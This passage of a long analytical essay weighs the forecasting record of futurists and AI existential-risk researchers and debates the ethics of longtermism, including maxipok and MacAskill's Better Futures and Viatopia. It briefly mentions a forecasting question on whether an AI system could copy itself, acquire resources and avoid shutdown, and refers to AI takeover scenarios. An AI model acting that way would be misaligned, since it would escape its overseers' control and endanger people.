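Those questions were short-range, however, and the evidence on longer-range forecasts is less favorable. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes a study that went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. Their predictions had been too optimistic, and many of them had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. In a 1974 critique that RAND itself published, Harold Sackman complained that researchers had carried out hundreds of Delphi studies but hardly any critical tests of the method.

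### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* is easier to score because it contains a numbered list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight judges rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45% passed. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the highest rated, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives came near the bottom.

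About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright suggests that steady trends such as Moore's law may have made computing more predictable. This gives some support to people who forecast AI from trends in chips and spending, but predicting that businesses will use computers is very different from predicting what kinds of thinking a machine will be able to do.

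Whether 45% is good depends partly on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean they expected 90–95 of the 100 to come true. He admits that the wording is ambiguous and that Kahn and Wiener deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But their book also has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or about 17% to 83%. They should therefore have given anything on the first list a probability above 83%.

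On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. A forecaster who gives 100 events a 90% chance each, and sees 45 of them happen, gets an average Brier score of 0.45 (lower is better). Kahn and Wiener would have scored 0.25 by giving every event on their list a 50% chance.

### How good is half right?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was less worried by the same result. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and readers often replied that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. To test that objection, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score forecasts by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

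Over about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files covering roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction, picked out the predictions and graded them. The table below gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last column shows how the rates change if ambiguous results count as misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
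|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who forecast in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right, while Heinlein got one of 17. Karnofsky thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than these writers' predictions, because the writers were mostly making casual guesses, while AI forecasters spend thousands of hours on evidence and practise calibration. That is plausible, but he had a stake in the answer, and extra effort doesn't always improve accuracy, for example when an elaborate model depends on one poorly known number.

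Grading also depends on the grader's judgment. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions about 2009 that he had made a decade earlier, and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. In 2013 volunteers graded his predictions for 2009 and found about as many false as true. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser were colleagues and mostly agree on the facts. Muehlhauser asks whether forecasters knew how uncertain they were, and Kahn and Wiener apparently didn't. Karnofsky asks whether forecasters can pick out interesting possibilities with a decent chance of coming true, and thinks a hit rate of 40–50% shows that they can. That may be enough for a funder to take an idea seriously, but it is no reason to trust a forecaster who gives a prediction a 90% chance.

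Neither of them shows how hard the predictions were. Nobody asked ordinary educated people in 1967 which of Kahn and Wiener's innovations they expected, so there is nothing to compare the 45% with. Karnofsky mentions two other reviews of old forecasts, which found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but without a baseline, the first may only have covered easier questions. The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology studied forecasts more systematically. Its *Retrospective Analysis of Long-term Forecasts* reports that, in earlier work for the American defence department, the firm had found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones, and that forecasts made from quantitative information were more accurate than the rest. Open Philanthropy paid the firm to look at long-range forecasts on other subjects, but Muehlhauser found the new results hard to learn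 from too.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself and waiting for the answers. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts over almost twenty years. According to *Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of the study, each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts spread ten points among the three. Because the outcomes covered every possibility, Tetlock could compare the experts with someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, which he called the dart-throwing chimpanzee.

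On average, the experts in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than random guessing, and simple statistical rules did better than the experts. Those he called hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea, did worse than the foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. These results give reason to doubt some confident futurists, and equal reason to doubt confident theorists of AI.

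Muehlhauser found that the "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's study mostly covered three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005. People often cite the study as proof that forecasting fails beyond five years. Accuracy did fall towards chance over the three to five years, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people quote the study. In some of the longer-range results, which Tetlock and colleagues published in 2023, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So some events can be forecast decades ahead better than others, and experts may have an advantage in slow-moving subjects with few actors, though it isn't obvious that AI is such a subject.

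### When scenarios made forecasts worse

The same book reports an experiment that futurists seldom mention. Tetlock asked experts to work through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, which then seemed in danger of losing Quebec. He hoped that imagining more possibilities would make them less dogmatic. It did, but their probability estimates became less accurate, and the foxes' estimates worsened more than the hedgehogs'.

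The reason is that a possibility seems more likely once someone describes how it could happen. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 25% chance of breaking up and a 75% chance of staying together. She then reads three stories about a break-up, one starting with a referendum, one with a budget crisis and one with a dispute over language. She gives each story a 15% chance, which raises her total for a break-up to 45%. Nothing in the stories weakens her case for survival, so she leaves that at 75%, and her probabilities now add up to 120%. If she scales them back to 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 37.5%, up from 25%, though she has learned nothing new about Canada. Foxes were more vulnerable to this because they find more stories plausible. For once, it helped hedgehogs to dismiss stories that didn't fit their theory.

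Canada stayed together, so a higher probability of break-up earned a worse score. Many scenario planners refuse to attach probabilities to scenarios for this reason, so the result doesn't show that scenarios are useless. But people in the AI existential risk community who read several vivid accounts of an AI takeover and then estimate its probability may overestimate it in the same way. So may a client who is given four scenarios by a futurist and left to guess the odds, though nobody else sees the client's estimates.

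A little training seems to prevent the damage. From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock helped run the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in the forecasting tournament that Jason Matheny started at IARPA. *Better forecasting*, by the same blogger as the summary of Tetlock's book, reports that some volunteers got less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught people to question their assumptions and consider best and worst cases, but also that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 100%. In the first year, both groups forecast better than volunteers who got no training, and the group that studied probability did best.

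### What the Good Judgment Project showed

Thousands of volunteers in the project made more than a million forecasts on some 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Each year Tetlock and his colleagues took the best 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. Most of them did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if they had just been lucky. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) argues that well-designed tournaments can answer otherwise unanswerable questions about judgement. It was right in this case, because the project showed that some people are better at forecasting than others and that practice, feedback and teamwork help.

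Most of the questions resolved within one to six months, as Muehlhauser points out. They also had clear definitions and usually a history of similar events. Cooke accepts that superforecasting has been extremely successful on short-term yes-or-no questions but sees much less promise beyond a few years, and notes that researchers still argue about whether the comparisons with subject experts were fair. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has been well calibrated on the questions that have resolved, but its questions about 2100 have not.

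### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, at what became the Forecasting Research Institute, tried to use these methods to forecast as far ahead as 2100. They recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate. From June to October, the participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The final median estimates of the superforecasters and the experts were far apart.

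| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The experts in the first two rows are the AI specialists. The organisers paid for good arguments as well as accurate forecasts, and people who disagreed had months to persuade each other, but they hardly changed their views. The Delphi panels of 1964 had converged within four rounds, even though the panellists never met and saw only a summary of each other's reasons. Convergence may therefore reflect the format more than the accuracy of the forecasts.

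The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group of eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, who spent eight weeks on the subject. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20% among the worried, and from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come, since the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried 40%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

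### Scoring the tournament on AI

By 2025 the institute was able to score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, but both had badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI performance on mathematics and other tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

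The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about how fast green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air would become cheap. A general habit of caution therefore can't explain their error on AI, and a correction that improved the AI forecasts would have made the climate forecasts worse if the same correction had been applied to them.

The AI experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but this doesn't show that their 3% estimate of extinction risk is more accurate than the superforecasters' 0.38%. When the institute compared individuals, it found no relation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of extinction risk. This is not very surprising, because extinction also depends on whether very capable systems would try to harm people and whether anyone could stop them. A mathematics test provides little evidence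 about either.

### Surveys that keep moving

Surveys of AI researchers have shifted toward earlier dates, consistent with the tournament's errors. The 2022 survey gave a median of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2164 for the full automation of labour. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 2047 and 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question without changing the definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, which is about as much as the first of these forecasts moved in a year of extraordinary progress. They also cite an older finding, based on a small set of predictions, that forecasters tend to place the arrival of advanced AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they make the prediction.

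That pattern no longer holds. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, or from fifty years away to seven. If forecasters are using all their evidence, their next revision should be about equally likely to be earlier or later. A shift of 37 years in six means that either the old forecasts were much too late or the new ones are much too early, and it gives little reason to treat either as well measured.

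The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and questions them repeatedly to track how their views change. In the panel's 2025 results, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed more about particular events. A quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. If AI does solve one by then, a forecast of 81% would get a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% would get 0.49 (lower is better). One question isn't enough to tell which experts have better judgement, but there will be hundreds of questions if the panel continues for ten years.

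Forecasts that extended a trend were also too low, though by less. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and doubling every seven months would have taken it to about seven hours by November 2026. METR's figure that month was up to 27 hours, about four times as long, though its tasks had become harder, so the comparison is not exact. METR also reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Someone extending the trend in early 2025 would still have expected far more progress than most of the experts in the 2022 tournament did.

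Forecasters have underestimated what AI can do, but they have also overestimated how useful it is at work. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. Economists and AI researchers predicted that AI tools would save the programmers nearly 40% of their time. The tools made them 19% slower, and afterwards the programmers still believed that they had been about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial suggests that even the people closest to the work may not notice when AI fails to help.

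### Whether foresight improves decisions

Futurists can fairly object that none of this tests their methods. They use scenarios and horizon scans (systematic searches for early signs of change) to help people make better decisions, so the right test would be whether those decisions improved. Few studies have tested this, and Cooke calls the lack of rigorous evaluation of foresight tools a major research gap.

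Horizon scanning has the best evidence. In 2009 the conservation scientist William Sutherland and colleagues used a Delphi-like process to choose 15 emerging issues that might affect wildlife. When they reviewed the list ten years later, they found that five issues, including microplastic pollution and laboratory-grown meat, had become widely important, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. This is a respectable result, but the team assessed its own choices, and the review couldn't show how many important issues the scan had missed.

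The evidence on scenarios comes mostly from business schools. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, students who worked through scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, this was probably an improvement. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf with about 250 management students, scenario planning improved the students' decisions and made them less dependent on how a problem was worded. But these were classroom decisions with no consequences for a real company.

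A few researchers have looked at real companies. René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum (2018) assessed how well prepared multinational firms were in 2008 for the future, and compared their results in 2015. The well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown three times as much. However, well-run companies with money to spare are more likely to have a foresight department, and would probably have done well without one.

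The field's favourite success story has a similar weakness. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's team at Shell wrote scenarios in which oil producers forced up the price, and the company was better prepared than its rivals when the producers did so in 1973. The scenarios may well have helped. But people tell this story because the shock came, and nobody has collected stories of companies that prepared for shocks that never came.

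*How Accurate Are Your Forecasts? (2009)*, from a futurists' journal, gives reasons why practitioners rarely check their forecasts. They often make forecasts only to indicate a range of possibilities, and the work usually belongs to the client and is confidential. Changing conditions make old forecasts obsolete, so practitioners have little incentive to go back to them. Clients also act on a forecast at about the time they get it, so "in a sense" its eventual accuracy doesn't matter. The first two reasons are good ones. The last is true for the client who has already acted, but future clients would presumably want to know how accurate a practitioner's past forecasts were.

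Cooke adds a problem unrelated to incentives. People use foresight to avoid trouble, and if they succeed, the scenario never happens. A fair test would compare people who did the exercise with similar people who didn't. Imagine 200 companies, half of them randomly chosen to do scenario planning, and suppose it helps only in a crisis, which hits one company in twenty each year. After three years, each group would have had about 15 crises. If scenario planning raised the share of companies that coped from 60% to 80%, researchers would expect 12 successes in the scenario-planning group and nine in the other. A difference of three could easily be luck, even though the benefit would be large. A convincing trial would need funding and many more companies or years.

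### How far the evidence reaches

Scoring forecasts has shown that some people forecast better than others over a few months and that training helps. It has also shown how badly nearly everyone misjudged AI. That counts in the method's favour, because a forecaster who had only said in 2022 that AI "might surprise us" could now claim to have been right. But success over a few months doesn't give forecasters the same authority about the end of the century. Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show whose estimates were better. If humanity is still here, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI over the experts' 3% by odds of only about 1.03 to 1.

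Futurists were right to warn against planning only for what experts think likely. A government that in 2022 ignored every AI development given less than a one-in-ten chance would have ignored the Olympiad medal. The general claim that nobody can predict the long-term future goes too far, given the results on nuclear weapons and on computing in *The Year 2000*. The claim that scenarios lead to better decisions is still mostly unproven. Forecasters' failures on AI don't support it, because nobody scored a set of scenarios from 2022 to see whether they would have prepared anyone better.

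## How each side decides what a good future is

Forecasting scores and scenario trials can't determine which future people should want. Both communities admit that they care about the answer, but they bring it into their work at different points. Futurists usually take up values during a project, by asking people what they hope for. Existential risk researchers have to settle part of the question beforehand, because they can't call a loss of potential a catastrophe without some idea of what humanity could have become.

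### Polak's images of the future

The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak gave futurists their main reason for taking hopes seriously. In *The Image of the Future*, he surveyed Western history from the ancient world to his own time. He concluded that a culture flourishes while its picture of the future is vivid and hopeful, and that it doesn't last long once the picture fades. He argued that people who can imagine a radically different world stop taking the present one for granted and start to work towards the one they imagine. He feared that modern Europeans had almost lost the ability to imagine such a world.

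Polak sorted cultures by whether they believe things are heading somewhere good and whether they believe people can do anything about it. A believer who waits for God to bring paradise is hopeful but passive. AI risk researchers often expect trouble by default but think people can prevent it.

Polak's historical claim is hard to test. A rich and confident society will probably imagine its future with confidence, so its images of the future may be a result of its success. Polak also chose his own cases. A historian would have to date the changes in a culture's images and in its fortunes separately, and show that the images usually changed first. The claim is easier to believe on a small scale. The chip makers who planned around Moore's law were following an image of the future, and that image did drive their work.

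Some of the people who joined the AI existential risk community may have come to it after losing a religious faith. In *Treacherous Utopia*, an article in Farsight, the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, Émile Torres describes losing a Christian faith and then reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The book again offered eternal life, now supported by graphs of technological progress.

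### Jungk's future workshop

Robert Jungk developed the future workshop as a procedure for working with the hopes of people who had no experts working for them. He and Norbert Müllert published a handbook on it in 1981. Such a workshop might bring together 25 nurses, porters and patients at a hospital that is about to give most of its diagnostic work to an AI system.

In the preparation phase, the organisers agree on the topic, explain the rules and hang large sheets of paper on the walls. In the critique phase, everyone says briefly what is wrong or what they fear, and an organiser writes it all down. One nurse expects to take the blame for the machine's mistakes. A patient complains that nobody explains her results even now. The participants then vote on which complaints matter most and group them into themes.

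In the fantasy phase, participants turn the complaints into their opposites and imagine a hospital where money, law and technology are no obstacle. Nobody may say that an idea won't work. Someone proposes that every patient get an hour with a doctor who has read everything about the case. Small groups then develop the most popular ideas into sketches of a whole hospital.

In the implementation phase, the group returns to the objections. It asks what stands in the way of each sketch, which parts could still work and who would help. The hour with a doctor might become a more modest demand that the hospital use the time saved by AI for longer appointments instead of cutting jobs. Two people agree to take this to the board, and the group arranges to meet again to see what happened.

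The order of the phases matters because, if people could object during the fantasy phase, those who are used to being listened to would soon bring everyone back to the existing plan. The phases also produce a preferable future during the project, instead of starting from one the organisers chose.

Some futurists wanted to examine those preferences as well as collect them. Wendell Bell devoted the second volume of his *Foundations of Futures Studies* to arguing that people can test value judgements rationally. Anyone who calls a future good should be able to give reasons, and many of those reasons are factual claims that could be false. For example, a patient may want a human to diagnose her because she believes doctors make fewer mistakes than machines, and the hospital can check whether they do.

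An existential risk researcher would still have good reasons to object. Workshop preferences are often vague. Everyone at the hospital can agree that AI should serve patients, including people who will disagree as soon as that means giving something up. The group may also be unrepresentative, because it consists of whoever could spare the day. Even in a random sample of 25, a view held by 60% of the town would be in the minority about 15% of the time. The workshop also can't include people who will be born in 2150. The participants may care about them, but nothing in the four phases requires it.

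### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

Existential risk researchers take future people into account from the start, because how bad an existential catastrophe would be depends on how much good the future could have held. Bostrom tries to estimate that amount in "Astronomical Waste" (2003).

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, or roughly 10^23 lives per century. He also gives a much higher figure of 10^38, for minds that run on computers powered by the stars. On the lower figure, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of some 30 trillion potential lives.

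Bostrom still concludes that a utilitarian should accept a very long delay to make the future slightly safer. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled supercluster would flourish for one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, the same as one extra percentage point of existential risk. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on an effective altruist site, notes that writers who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from never expanding, not from expanding late.

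The same arithmetic makes tiny reductions in risk look enormously valuable. Cutting the chance of losing 10^23 lives per century by one in a million is worth 10^17 lives per century, about a million times as many people as have ever lived. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Under his maxipok rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

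### What the arithmetic assumes

The first assumption in Bostrom's sum is that a happy life that never begins is a loss, much like a death. This is a claim in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Many people instead think that failing to create someone harms nobody. If only the eight billion people alive today count, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction is worth 8,000 lives.

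The sum also assumes that the future lives would be good. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that the future will probably be good on balance, because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu accept this premise about motives but doubt his conclusion, because harm is so much easier to do. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. People could therefore cause enormous harm by accident, or as a side effect of looking after those close to them. Persson and Savulescu want to make people morally better, by biological means if necessary, a proposal that won't reassure anyone who already distrusts transhumanists.

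The second assumption is that people should multiply tiny probabilities by huge values and act on the result. A project with one chance in a trillion of achieving the one-in-a-million cut would be worth 100,000 lives a century, more than most hospitals save. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. One way to avoid it is to cap how good a future can be. But MacAskill and Guive Assadi show in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that a cap creates another problem. If a pleasant future on Earth is already near the cap and there is no limit to how bad a future can be, any chance above one in 10^22 of a universe full of suffering would make human survival bad on balance.

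The third assumption, tractability, is that somebody can reduce the risk and that the reduction lasts. The philosopher David Thorstad, the subject of the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, objects that such calculations leave out background risk, the danger that remains in later centuries. Suppose each century is worth *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, this comes to 4*v*. Eliminating this century's risk raises it to 5*v*, a gain of one century's value.

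Background risk undermines Bostrom's large numbers even more. The Virgo Supercluster is over 100 million light years across, so settling it would take many millions of years. With a risk of just 0.1% per century, the chance of surviving ten million years is below one in 10^43. Astronomical stakes therefore require the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. There is some reason to believe this, since a disaster on one planet might spare the others. But hostile AI could follow people to other star systems. The hypothesis is also a forecast about 100,000 centuries, and the community making it has good forecasting results only over a few months.

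MacAskill has since given another reason why preventing human extinction might be worth less than the simple sum suggests. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we didn't. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, the value of preventing human extinction might be about 75% lower.

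| What counts | Value of a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|
| All future lives, with minds running on computers | 10^32 lives per century |
| All future lives, biological humans only | 10^17 lives per century |
| The same, if other species or aliens would probably replace us | 2.5 × 10^16 lives per century |
| Only people alive today | 8,000 lives, once |

The last row is the community's best reply to the worry about tiny probabilities. Even at $1 million a life, 8,000 lives would justify spending $8 billion. Some of the probabilities also aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 means about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the far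 future.

This reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up maxipok. A cause worth 8,000 lives has to compete with malaria nets and vaccines, and it will sometimes rank below them. The reply also changes the advice about how fast to develop technology, as Bostrom saw in 2003. If only people alive now count, and new technology could greatly lengthen their lives, some of them lose that chance with each year of delay.

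### Whose idea of potential

Torres's main objection in Farsight is that longtermism trivialises the suffering of people alive today, because the hundreds of millions in extreme poverty count for almost nothing next to 10^17 future lives. Torres also thinks that the community has one particular future in mind, in which trillions of enhanced or digital people spread through space, and that it reflects the outlook of the white, male, wealthy Westerners who thought of it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised the definition of existential risk on similar grounds.

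The charge is fair when applied to Bostrom's early work, which counts it as a catastrophe if people never become posthuman, a view much of humanity wouldn't share. It applies less to the systems wave of researchers, who can study a failing food supply without deciding what humanity should become.

Torres also warns that believers in a glorious future could use it to justify mass violence, and cites Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* that states should be willing to bomb data centres abroad even at the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people. By Torres's own figures, a nuclear war might kill five billion people and leave three billion, whereas Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Someone that sure of extinction would risk nuclear war even if they gave no weight to people not yet born. The argument depends on his confidence that AI will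 kill everyone, so the right way to challenge it is to ask for his evidence.

Anders Sandberg, answering Torres in the same article, says he has never met a longtermist who condones violence and he regards the calculations about vast future populations mainly as an academic exercise. Since nobody knows what lives people will want, he says, "we have reason to maintain the openness of the future". On this view, extinction and permanent totalitarianism are bad because they rule out so many possible good lives. He would also spread effort across several causes in case one moral theory is wrong. Bostrom and Ord's "moral parliament", which gives each theory delegates in proportion to its plausibility, is a more formal version of the same caution.

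De Jouvenel could have agreed with Sandberg about openness. Openness is neutral between many ideals, such as a religious community, a socialist one and a colony on Mars, but not between all of them. Some people would like humanity to give up superintelligent machines for good, and a policy of keeping every option open would stop them from binding their descendants. Waiting can also harm people with diseases that faster research might cure.

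### "Better Futures"

Until recently the community wrote much more about what to avoid than about what to aim for. The largest attempt to change this is *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works. He wrote some of them with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell. *Better Futures* breaks the value of the future into two factors. *Surviving* is the chance of avoiding a future worth almost nothing. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be if we avoid that, as a share of the best we could realistically achieve.

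For illustration, MacAskill puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. Removing all risk to survival would then raise the chance of surviving by 20 percentage points, but a surviving future would be worth only 10% of the best feasible one, so the gain would be 2% of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. MacAskill doesn't conclude that survival work should stop, because he suspects that Flourishing is harder to improve.

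The result depends heavily on the 10%. MacAskill used to put the figure below 1%, moved to about 10% after hearing new arguments, and then settled on 5–10%. He and Moorhouse defend a low figure by describing a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living at peace on a restored Earth, then asking what could still be wrong with it. Its people might own conscious digital workers the way we own software. They might be wrong about what makes a life go well, or leave the other galaxies empty. On some moral views, any of these mistakes would lose most of the value.

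Their simplest model multiplies such factors together. If five independent factors each fall at random between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/32, or about 3%. If the factors always rise and fall together, the average is 1/6, more than five times as high. MacAskill notes that this is an argument for putting one group in charge of everything. He finds the argument intriguing but warns against it because centralised power has a terrible record. The result also depends heavily on the choice to multiply the factors, since averaging them would give an expected value of 1/2. Neither version allows for a future worse than nothing.

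The series also measures value in an unusual way. One future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and extinction is preferable to getting the lesser one for certain. If most good futures fall well short of the best, we should therefore prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of many futures that sound wonderful. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this isn't intuitive, and say it might still be wrong to gamble with other people's lives this way.

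*Beyond Existential Risk* uses these ideas to argue against maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from terrorism from 1% to zero, but would make all later centuries 5% worse through conformity and authoritarian control. If a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 100, then the future is worth 95 for certain with the government and an expected 99 without it. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because it lowers the risk of extinction.

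The rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless, because then only avoiding the worthless ones would make much difference. Bostrom once suggested that sufficiently good civilisations would tend towards the best path over time. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi reply that several groups with different values may divide up space, which would leave the future's total value somewhere in the middle. A reader objected, in a comment on a forum post about the paper, that most such permanent arrangements would make the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, so they would already count as existential catastrophes. This objection may rescue the rule, but only if people first agree on how good the future could have been.

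### A waystation

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a waystation, a society well placed to find its way to an excellent future. Such a society would have material abundance, very little catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures open and let better arguments win over time. He argues against aiming for a utopia because each generation's perfect society tends to look dreadful to its descendants. He also thinks that fixing one urgent problem at a time won't work, because superintelligent AI will bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to rank them.

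*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), the forum version of the same essay, defines viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. One reader asked why anybody who can't describe utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The definition makes that question harder to answer, because nobody can tell whether a society meets it without some estimate of how good the best feasible future would be. MacAskill's analogy is a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but can tell that an education will help. The analogy works for low risk and abundance, which nearly everyone wants, but less well for letting better arguments win. Another reader pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better.

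The subject has grown quickly. Forethought's staff page *William MacAskill* lists thirteen pieces by him from January to April 2026, on subjects such as world government, an international AGI project and the character that AI systems should have. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the American constitution, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. The effective altruists' main forum spent a week in April 2026 discussing the 2025 series. *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced the discussion as a choice between avoiding catastrophe and improving the futures in which we survive.

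Little of this seems to draw on futures studies. The four main essays in *Better Futures* cite philosophers, economists, cosmologists and LessWrong posts, but not Polak, Jungk, de Jouvenel or any article from the journal *Futures*. *Beyond Existential Risk* doesn't cite those three writers or the journal either. MacAskill's examples of earlier positive visions come from the heads of AI companies, Bostrom, Eric Drexler and the philosopher Robert Nozick. The only person he calls a futurist is Kevin Kelly, who is best known as a magazine editor.

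Futurists had written about much of this before. MacAskill's plan for structured deliberation resembles the "surmising forum" that de Jouvenel proposed, a standing public institution where experts would present and debate possible futures. Polak would have recognised the complaint that almost nobody offers a hopeful picture of what comes next, though he would probably have objected to the distrust of utopias. He valued utopias for making the present look changeable, which they can do even if nobody builds them.

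Futurists who distrusted Bostrom's posthuman ideal in 2002 had a reason to avoid his work. But *Better Futures* rejects any fixed ideal and argues for keeping many futures open. This is close to what the founders of futures studies wanted, yet the paper cites none of them. Disagreement over values can't easily explain this omission. MacAskill and his colleagues probably didn't know the literature or didn't expect it to be useful.

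## Who takes part and whose futures count

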